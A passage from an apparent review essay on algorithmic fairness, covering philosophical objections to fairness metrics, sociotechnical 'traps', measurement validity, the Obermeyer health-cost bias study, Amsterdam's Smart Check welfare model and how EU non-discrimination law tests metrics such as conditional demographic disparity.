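One reply is that people differ from coins. Anyone can learn how likely a coin is to land heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant, so it has to estimate the risk from what other people did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that this difference matters morally because people have a right to be treated as individuals, which other considerations can outweigh. A metric that is unnecessary for coins might therefore be necessary for predictions about people. In a later summary with the same title, Hertweck (2023) adds that even where it is acceptable to judge people by data about others, the judgement must be fair, and the metrics can help ensure that.

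This reply leaves the question open and does not show that any metric is necessary for fairness. It is also hard to apply to a second version of Hedden's case, which allows any well-calibrated model of reoffending or default, including one trained on other people's records. If a researcher randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms, the model can fail the ten criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

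A stronger reply is that nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, so the example cannot rule out that a metric is necessary for fairness to groups with a history like that of Black Americans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, which covers work up to 2025, describes several arguments of this kind. David Gray Grant points out that people in poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan often have no way to show it, because they share so many recorded traits with people who would not. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without burdening others unreasonably. An advantage of their standard is that a developer cannot meet it by making predictions worse for everyone else.

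Other critics object to calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. Lily Hu argued in 2025 that a score calibrated for Black and white people cannot also be calibrated for all the other groups they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Calibration by race therefore need not make a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, which was the main reason for wanting calibration.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, compares algorithms with ordinary hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and past discrimination has left 180 of the men but only 20 of the women qualified. A committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Of the applicants it judges qualified, 84 percent of the men and 27 percent of the women are. Few people would say that this committee is biased against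 men, so Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason to hold an algorithm to a different standard. But the case involves unequal predictive values, which Hedden also considers compatible with fairness. It counts against calibration only if the committee's two verdicts are treated as risk scores.

### Hellman on the balance of errors

A court that sets a cut-off for risk scores has to decide how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that fairness requires the court to give these two mistakes the same relative weight for every group. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the court may be weighing the mistakes differently.

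In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. This ratio depends partly on base rates, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that someone worried less about wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous. Suppose a lender had a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent for two groups of applicants. If 50 of the 100 applicants in group A were creditworthy, the lender would make ten mistakes of each kind. If 20 of the 100 in group B were creditworthy, it would make 16 false positives and four false negatives. The ratio would be 1 in group A and 4 in group B, although the error rates were identical.

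Hellman therefore treats a gap in the ratio between groups as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof. Hedden's case does not refute this. His predictor makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B, but an investigator who saw the gap would find that the predictor uses the same cut-off for everyone and could drop the suspicion. Comparing the ratios would raise no suspicion about the lender in the original example, whose ratio is 1 in both groups, although a court might still ask why it approves so few people in group B.

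The harm a mistake does also depends on the decision it leads to. If judges used COMPAS to offer support services instead of custody, Black defendants would benefit from the false positives. Robert Long, who rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, argues that a decision-maker should use different cut-offs for different groups when the same mistake harms one group more, as when high bail is set for people with little money. US law may forbid this when the groups are defined by race.

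Philosophical sources can get the statistics wrong too. The encyclopedia entry defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are mistaken. By that definition, the COMPAS rates would be 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, which reverses ProPublica's finding. The usual definition divides the number of mistaken positive predictions by the number of people who did not reoffend, which gives 45 and 23 percent. The error gives some support to Carey and Wu's complaint that philosophical work neglects the technical side.

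### Ideal standards in an unjust society

Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society, from non-ideal theory, which deals with how to act in an unjust one. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued that much work on fair machine learning is a simple form of ideal theory. A researcher picks an equality that would exist in a just world, measures how far the real world departs from it, and counts any reduction in the gap as progress. This approach leaves out how the gap arose, who is responsible for correcting it, and how the correction will affect people.

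In a just society, groups A and B might well repay at the same rate and get loans at the same rate. Approving 30 more people in group B today would match that society's approval rates, but it would not give group B the incomes they would have there, and most of the new borrowers would default. If employers caused the difference, the bank may also be the wrong institution to correct it.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, defend a version of the ideal approach. Where the law protects an attribute, they want developers to train and test models against a "fictitious, normatively desired world", one without the effects of that attribute that society has decided to disregard. This makes the ideal explicit, so people can argue about it, but it does not answer Fazelpour and Lipton's objection, because a borrower has to repay the loan in the real world.

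Non-ideal arguments can also support acting. In later work, Hellman holds that a lender has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice by refusing loans to people whom discrimination has made poorer, although other reasons may outweigh this one. Benjamin Eidelson is more concerned with consequences, arguing that society suffers when disadvantage keeps following racial lines. Both reasons apply even if the lender's data are accurate, and comparing error rates is not designed to detect such cases.

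### Can race or sex be treated as a separate cause?

Counterfactual fairness compares a model's decision about a person with the decision it would have made if that person had belonged to another group. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected in 2020 that race and sex are not separate causes that an analyst can switch while leaving the rest of a person's life intact. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer's model learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. A causal modeller would treat sex as a cause of the choice of degree. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, being expected and encouraged to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in that society. A model that favours applicants with the degree is then already using sex, even if nobody recorded it.

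This view also raises a problem for simpler comparisons. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and approves a white applicant with a higher income. An analyst who compares only people with equal incomes will find no discrimination. But if low income is partly what it means to be Black in an unequal society, that comparison removes some of what it was supposed to measure. Fabian Beigang's 2023 proposal applies the fairness metrics to matched pairs of people who differ only in their group, so it depends on the assumption that such pairs exist.

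Naftali Weinberger defends causal methods on the grounds that employers respond to signals of race, such as a name, rather than to race itself, and researchers can change those signals. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this when they put different names on equivalent résumés. The defence works well for decisions influenced by such signals. It is weaker for counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because their method also has to estimate how belonging to another group would have changed a person's education and income.

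Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about what makes a trait a proxy for race. Some call it a proxy if it correlates strongly with race, and others only if it predicts the outcome solely because of that correlation. Under the second definition, a ZIP code is not a proxy in lending, because it also carries information about wealth. Hellman looks at history instead and counts the ZIP code as a proxy because housing discrimination helped create the correlation. US courts sometimes ask whether someone chose the trait in order to exclude a group. A developer who wants to remove proxies from a model has to pick a definition first, and that choice changes which data they would remove.

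### Reasons for and against a metric

These arguments give a developer reasons to use a metric in one setting but not another. Equal rates make sense for flood rescue, where everyone needs the same thing, but not for a treatment that harms healthy people. Equalized odds is easier to defend when people control the recorded outcome than when discrimination has shaped it. Bothmann and colleagues start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally, and they reduce the preparation to three questions. What makes two people equal for this decision? Which attributes, if any, does the law or society protect? How should treatment vary with the answer to the first question? They compare the third question to setting tax rates, which rise with income in steps that a legislature chooses.

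Philosophers still disagree about what can be fair or unfair. Bothmann and colleagues hold that only actions towards people can be fair or unfair, so a model can at most cause unfairness. Hedden allows that a prediction can be objectionable even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club assumes that a Black man works there. A developer who agrees with Hedden could start with a model's scores, but one who agrees with Bothmann and colleagues would have to examine the whole decision before calling the model unfair.

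Philosophers also disagree about whether fairness always involves a comparison. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman discuss a lending model that learns from a few old records to associate the name Jamila with default. If the name has no connection with race or any other protected attribute, they do not think one bank wrongs a creditworthy Jamila by using the model. If every bank uses it, she cannot borrow anywhere, and they think that may be wrong. Error rates could be equal across races and sexes in both situations.

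## From 2019: the argument for studying the whole social system

Bothmann and colleagues want developers to examine a whole decision before calling a model unfair, so someone has to define where the decision begins and ends. A loan decision could include only the score, or also the staff and rules around it.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that computer scientists draw the boundary of the system they study too close to the model. Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, a habit called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness is a property of courts and labour markets, so studying a model alone is not enough to find it. Two of the five co-authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the 2015 paper that reduced disparate impact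 to the four-fifths rule, so they were partly criticizing their own work.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five mistakes they call traps. The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that has to be fair. A company may promise that its pretrial risk score recommends release at similar rates for different races, but judges make the decisions. Suppose the score recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges overrule 10 of those recommendations in one group and 30 in the other. They release 70 people from the first group and 50 from the second, so the actual release rates are not similar. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw a risk score tended to rate Black defendants as higher risk than their scores indicated, and white defendants as lower risk.

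Programmers also value code that works anywhere. The portability trap is moving a fairness method into a setting where its assumptions fail. Selbst and colleagues cite the game-based training method of Agarwal and colleagues as an example of portable design, because it fits around any standard learning algorithm, whatever the algorithm predicts. They illustrate the trap with French engineers whose light bulbs and generators failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

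The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks US law, but one who fires her for another reason may not, although she loses her job either way. A metric that looks only at outcomes cannot tell these cases apart. Mathematics also cannot choose between conflicting metrics. In a first screening of résumés, a false negative ends an applicant's chances and a false positive costs the employer an interview, so false negatives matter more. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. (Selbst and colleagues make a slip here and at one point rank the two hiring errors the other way round.)

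The ripple effect trap is to forget that people change their behaviour when a new tool arrives. When two similar hospitals bought CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could interpret the images. Punishment has at least seven recognized purposes, and a score for the risk of reoffending could lead judges to care more about one of them, locking up dangerous people, because it is the one with a number attached. Defendants may also adapt by lying if they guess the purpose of the questions, such as how many of their friends had been arrested, which was on a questionnaire that COMPAS partly relied on.

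Solutionism, the last trap, is the assumption that the answer must be technology. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime without calculating risk scores for them. Selbst and colleagues advise developers to check for this trap first and work backwards through the list. Some developers have no choice. Pennsylvania law, for example, requires a risk tool for sentencing.

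The paper supports its argument with cases and theory from science and technology studies. It does not count how often projects fall into each trap or test whether developers who use the checklist build fairer systems. Following the advice can also be expensive, because a tool fitted closely to one court may need rebuilding for the next, which a small court may not be able to afford. Selbst and colleagues accept that including every person and institution would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge's response to the score.

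### Faults in the measurement

Even a developer who looks only at the model has to trust the data. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrowed ideas that psychologists and political scientists use to check their measurements. They start from the fact that nobody can directly observe creditworthiness, teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. Social scientists call these constructs and infer them from things they can observe, such as past payments, test scores or arrests. Every such inference involves assumptions.

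One check on a measurement is reliability, meaning that it stays the same if the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

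The other check is validity, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista, as a measure of social and economic status should |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records miss undetected crimes and include false arrests |
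| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Health costs depend on access to care as well as on illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally sick |
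| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers expect of the construct? | People of low status tend to have worse health, but wealthy students have low incomes and good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Scores based on test results encouraged teachers to teach to the test |

Errors in the data can make a fairness metric wrong. The lender in the earlier example has a true positive rate of 80 percent in both groups. Suppose ten more people in group B would repay, but the lender's records list them as defaulters and it refuses them all. Group B then has 30 creditworthy applicants, not the 20 on record, and the lender approves 16 of them. The real rate is 53 percent, but the rate calculated from the records is still 80 percent, so the lender appears to satisfy equal opportunity.

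Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct, one whose meaning people dispute. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring two different ideas of fairness when they argued over COMPAS, so a better formula could not have settled what looked like a statistical disagreement. Presenting a dispute about values as mathematics also shuts out people who cannot follow the mathematics, including many defendants. The seven kinds of validity require researchers to state which idea of fairness they are measuring, but do not help anyone choose between the two. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that evaluate text.

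### Health costs in place of health needs

The clearest evidence for the measurement argument comes from the health-care tool that underestimated how sick Black patients were. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. For a programme of extra care, the hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could recommend them.

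Several standard checks would have missed the problem. The tool did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated for cost. Among the riskiest 5 percent, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A demographic parity check would have wrongly suggested that the tool favored Black patients, because it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. They made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those selected automatically. Jacobs and Wallach cite the rounded figure of 18 percent as surprisingly low without mentioning the 12 percent.

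Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with health instead of cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because of transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

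The often-quoted estimate that Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent without the bias comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. A working model could not copy this procedure, because the simulation used health information that was not available when the tool made its predictions. The researchers also trained three new models, identical except for the outcome they predicted.

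| Outcome predicted | Black share of the riskiest 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though it remained far below 46.5 percent. The count of conditions is also imperfect because it omits undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among patients with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

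Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily make a decision fairer. In this case, doctors did little to correct the tool. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked people at random from the same risk levels. Chance could easily explain the difference.

### Surveys of the criticism

By 2021 researchers had published enough criticism of technical approaches to fairness to warrant surveys of it. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) looked for unstated assumptions in both technical and social research. In the abstract they report reviewing 310 articles, but the two searches they describe produced 166 and 114, a total of 280.

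Dolata and colleagues argue that laws, organizations and algorithms affect one another, so a solution in one area can fail because of another. For example, a government may forbid companies to collect the data on ethnicity that most fairness methods need. They also criticize purely social proposals that ignore how algorithms work. Their section on other disciplines is broad but shallow. They describe reward in proportion to contribution as the dominant idea in philosophy, overlooking luck egalitarianism.

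Weinberg collected only criticisms, in 58 sources from 2015 to 2021, and sorted them into nine themes:

- how researchers define fairness
- how they choose the problem to solve
- what they leave out through abstraction
- how they classify people by race
- how companies use fairness claims to avoid regulation
- the exclusion of affected people from design
- data collection that lacks consent or transparency
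- "predatory inclusion", which brings marginalized groups into systems that exploit them
- neglect of long-term effects

The two surveys differ most in what they want to change. Dolata and colleagues assume that organizations will keep using algorithms for important decisions and want to improve the whole arrangement. Weinberg asks, as non-ideal theorists do, who benefits from that arrangement, and cites Rodrigo Ochigame's work on American insurance. When civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for setting prices by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter. Public debate then moved from whether insurers should group people by risk to whether they did so accurately.

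That history shows that a fairness metric can protect an industry from regulation, but not how often this happens. Weinberg searched for self-described critiques, so the survey can show what critics object to but not how common the faults are. The survey was part of a project that the US National Science Foundation and Amazon funded under a programme meant to encourage wider acceptance of AI. Weinberg discloses this and describes the survey as in "productive tension" with the programme's assumptions.

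### Measuring the research and the practice

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how far technical work dominates the field. Their paper, *Four Years of FAccT*, covers 224 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the field's main meeting, which also publishes work by lawyers and social scientists. They read and labelled the papers, modelled their vocabulary and mapped their citations. They found an outsized focus on machine learning and on quantitative work on fairness, which displaced discussion of policy and governance. Papers on accountability became more common over the period.

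Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. Of these, 44 reported expertise in science or engineering and 23 in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some reporting both. None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian. Respondents generally thought the research had had less practical effect than expected. The researchers disclose that they began the study convinced that the conference needed more varied topics and politics.

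Abeba Birhane and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022). They read four years of papers from the same conference and from a second one on AI, ethics and society, recording whether each paper dealt with a concrete use of AI and whether it named the groups at risk. They found that most papers had commendable aims but treated harm to marginalized groups superficially.

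Both studies support Carey and Wu's general picture, since a tilt towards formulas at the conference most open to other disciplines suggests a stronger one elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about surveys and textbooks, which neither study was designed to measure. They also measure different things, since a paper can discuss moral philosophy at length without naming anyone a system has hurt. Laufer and colleagues found that the conference did expose its members to ideas from other fields.

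*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) suggests a different problem in practice. It surveyed 73 researchers at Dutch institutions who work on machine learning and public health. Only 14 percent had used fairness metrics to assess bias, while 67 percent had used sensitivity analysis, which checks how results change under different assumptions or for different subgroups. About 72 percent did little or nothing to reduce bias, and 81 percent did little or no monitoring for fairness. Half said their organization had no training on the subject.

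Most of these respondents did not use metrics at all, although critics of technical fairness worry that researchers rely on them too heavily. Their definitions of fairness were still narrow. More than half described equal treatment or the protection of certain attributes, and none fit the category for context and accountability. But 84 percent would accept some loss of accuracy to make a model fairer, so lack of goodwill does not seem to be the main obstacle. Altamirano and colleagues call their sample exploratory and did not observe what respondents did, so the percentages describe these 73 people, not Dutch researchers in general.

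### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested technical fairness unusually thoroughly. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported that the city had built a model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Its developers chose a type of model that people can inspect. They used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and age.

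Tests still showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave the training records different weights, an approach related to Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, and the gap largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications and compared its flags with those of caseworkers. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city, which had hoped to improve on its caseworkers, abandoned the project that November.

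The training records may help explain the reversal. They came from past investigations, and the people officials chose to investigate were not a random sample of applicants. A correction that worked on those records would not necessarily work on all applicants, which is a version of the portability trap within a single city.

The case involved one model and one pilot, so it does not prove that a fair welfare model is impossible. It also counts in favour of fairness metrics, because the city used them to discover the bias both times. But the city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, opposed using an algorithm to look for wrongdoing among applicants at all, and equal error rates would not have met that more basic objection.

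### What formal methods can still do

Several computer scientists accept much of this criticism and still defend formal work. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues describe four things it can do without claiming to solve a social problem:

- It can diagnose a harm by measuring it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.
- It can make people state their assumptions, because a developer cannot train a model without choosing an outcome and deciding how much each mistake matters.
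- It can show the limits of a technical solution, as the proofs that fairness metrics conflict do.
- It can draw attention to an old injustice by giving people a new way to see it. The dispute over COMPAS, for example, made many more people aware of racial disparities in American courts.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to detect than discrimination by a person. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it. An investigator with access to an algorithm can check which outcome it predicts, examine its training data and see what happens when one input changes. Investigators can do this only if the law makes companies keep the algorithm and its training data and hand them over.

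The health-care study supports their argument, but it depended on access that outsiders rarely get. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they had the tool's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was designed to predict. They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 percent. The fix needed no new training method or fairness constraint, but the researchers had to know enough about medicine to see that cost was the wrong outcome to predict.

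Researchers have also built some of the critics' points into their mathematics, including the common objection that group averages can hide what happens to smaller groups. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from lighter-skinned men, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned women. If it approves only darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women, it approves half of all men, half of all women and half of the applicants of each skin tone, so checking sex or skin tone alone reveals no disparity. But when every combination is checked, some groups will be so small that gaps appear by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore replaces fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to each group's size and identify groups too small to support a conclusion.

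The same thesis looks beyond final decisions. A model might favour a group on one input and penalize it on another, leaving selection rates equal because the effects cancel out. To detect this, the auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each person's result, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. The thesis also studies effects that spread through networks, such as a route planner that saves drivers time but diverts passing trade from shops in particular neighbourhoods. These methods add to the mathematics some of the social context that Selbst and colleagues said it left out, but a city would still have to decide how to weigh drivers' time against the shops' lost trade.

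## From 2020: the definitions tested against European Union law

Judges also weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and European Union law gives them more discretion to do so than US law does. Four directives contain the EU's main rules on discrimination and set minimum standards for member states to write into national law. An employer may not discriminate by racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. For a lender, which sells a service, the only protected grounds under the directives are racial or ethnic origin and sex. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list of grounds, but it mainly binds public bodies.

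### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground. It requires a comparator, a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation who is treated better. The claimant does not have to prove intent, and the defendant can justify the treatment only under a few exceptions written into law. In *Test-Achats*, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the use of sex in pricing insurance.

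A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of *Kalliri*, a case about a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits. The rule did not mention sex but excluded far more women than men.

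*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviewed how courts apply each part of the test for indirect discrimination. The claimant first needs a suitable comparison group, which depends on the scope of the disputed rule. The Court once rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany.

The claimant must then show a particular disadvantage, for which the law sets no minimum size. The Court has found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80, 87 or 87.9 percent of the people affected. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that 60 percent would probably be too low. In the earlier example, 80 of the 130 people the lender refuses (62 percent) belong to group B. On the Advocate General's view, the lender's decisions might not raise a presumption of discrimination, although they fail the US four-fifths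 rule.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court described a better method of comparing the proportions of men and women who can and cannot satisfy the rule. In that case, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met a requirement of two years' employment, and the Court did not think the gap was large enough to indicate discrimination. The Court has praised this method several times since, but Wachter and colleagues found that the Court often looks at only one side of the comparison.

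Claimants can sometimes rely on common knowledge instead of statistics, as in a German case about job preferences for people who had done military service, which only men had to do. Once the claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. A defendant that withholds relevant information can make this shift more likely.

The lender would then have to show that it has a legitimate aim, such as avoiding defaults, and that its model is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If a less discriminatory model would serve the same aim, the lender must use it. In a US disparate-impact case, the plaintiff has to show that such an alternative exists, but in the EU the defendant has to show that its model is necessary.

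### Why Wachter and colleagues think fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality". Judges decide who counts as comparable, how serious the harm is and which evidence matters, and their answers may vary between countries and over time. A developer who builds a fixed threshold into a program makes those decisions in the judges' place. In a case about a job advertised by Amazon, for example, the right comparison group could be everyone in the world who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants, and a programmer has no authority to choose between them.

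They also argue that intuition, which European courts have relied on, works badly for algorithms. A judge can guess that a rule against part-time workers will affect mostly women, but not what a model with hundreds of inputs will do. Victims may not notice the discrimination either. An employee can see who got promoted, but a customer rarely learns what price or advertisement a website showed to someone else.

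Wachter and colleagues therefore want companies to produce standard statistics and courts to keep interpreting them. To choose a statistic, they looked at the comparisons that judges already make. Let D be a protected group's share of the people whom a rule disadvantages, and V its share of the people whom the rule favours. They found two tests in the case law:

- Demographic disparity: D > V
- Negative dominance: D > 50% > V

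The first test also checks for unequal selection rates. The second, negative dominance, checks whether the protected group makes up most of those rejected and a minority of those selected. The two tests work the same way for groups of equal size, which is why negative dominance caused few problems in the early cases about women. But it works poorly for smaller groups, as the table shows for a lender that approves 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

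| Applicants | Group B's share of approved people (V) | Group B's share of refused people (D) | Demographic disparity | Negative dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A, 100 from B | 20/70 = 29% | 80/130 = 62% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 from A, 10 from B | 2/52 = 4% | 8/58 = 14% | Yes | No |

The lender treats applicants from group B the same way in both rows, but the smaller group has no case under negative dominance. Wachter and colleagues add that a company could exploit this by dividing women into white women, Black women, Asian women and so on, until no subgroup made up a majority of the people it rejected. They urge courts to use demographic disparity instead.

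### Conditional demographic disparity

The statistic they recommend, conditional demographic disparity, makes the same comparison among people who share some further attribute, R:

D(R) > V(R)

They took the idea from Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders. It needs only the decisions, the protected attribute and R. The next table splits the lender's applicants first by working hours, using the figures from the earlier full-time work example, and then by the size of the loan.

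| Applicants | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Group B's share of approved people | Group B's share of refused people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 29% | 62% |
| Full-time workers | 48 of 60 | 16 of 20 | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 2 of 40 | 4 of 80 | 67% | 67% |
| Small loans | 30 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 32% | 64% |
| Large loans | 20 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 23% | 59% |

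Splitting the applicants by working hours removes the disparity completely, while splitting them by loan size leaves it almost unchanged. The lender would therefore prefer to split by working hours, and a claimant by loan size. The formula cannot be used to decide whether working hours are a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, and Wachter and colleagues leave that question to the court.

The Court's first case on indirect discrimination, *Bilka* (1986), shows why this choice matters. A department store excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. If the Court had compared only people with the same working hours, it would have found no disparity, even though the claimant was objecting to the use of working hours. The unconditional version might not have helped her either. The company reported that women made up 72 percent of its staff and received 81.3 percent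 of its pensions, which would mean they were over-represented among those who benefited. The Court disregarded these figures and looked at who was excluded.

Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, offer a causal rule for choosing what to hold constant. Some factors carry the effect of group membership to the decision. If discrimination by employers keeps members of group B in part-time jobs, comparing people with equal hours hides part of the effect, so an analyst should look at the overall gap between groups. Other factors, such as region, may be correlated with the group without being caused by it. The analyst should then compare people within each region and average the results. Ruggieri and colleagues admit that the two kinds of factor can be hard to tell apart. They also warn that a model can be fair on average and unfair within particular groups or places,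 so there is good reason to calculate the conditional statistic as well as the overall one.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell later sorted the common metrics by whether a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes without error would always satisfy them. They call the metrics that such a model always satisfies "bias-preserving". These include equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity, because a model that makes no errors has no unequal error rates. Metrics that the model can fail, such as demographic parity, conditional demographic disparity and counterfactual fairness, are "bias-transforming".

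Hardt and colleagues had objected to demographic parity because even perfect predictions can violate it. Wachter and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion because they view the records differently. If past injustice lowered repayment in group B, perfect predictions carry that injustice into the next round of loans.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unfair conditions as well as treating like cases alike. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems*, they believe the usual fairness metrics clash with that aim. A lender that satisfies equalized odds may still approve two groups at very different rates. A claimant can use that gap to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the lender then has to justify its model. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend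 bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people.

However, the gap in approvals creates the duty to justify, whether or not the lender used a metric. Calling a metric "bias-preserving" also assumes that the recorded difference between groups is a bias, which may not be true if one group has more cases of a disease.

Enforcing a bias-transforming metric can itself create legal problems. A lender that sets a lower cut-off for group B treats people differently because of their group. Weerts and colleagues compare this to a hiring quota, which EU law permits but never requires. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court rejected automatic quotas and accepted only flexible ones. A cut-off that a program applies to every applicant looks more like an automatic quota, so Weerts and colleagues describe using such methods lawfully as walking a tightrope.

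The Court has been clearer about levelling down. In *Cresco*, Austrian law gave a paid religious holiday to only some workers. The Court held that the employer could not restore equality by withdrawing the benefit and had to extend it to everyone. In *Milkova*, it said more generally that disadvantaged groups must receive the same benefits as the favoured group until new measures restore equal treatment. By analogy, a lender should reach demographic parity by making more loans to the disadvantaged group, not by making 30 fewer to group A.

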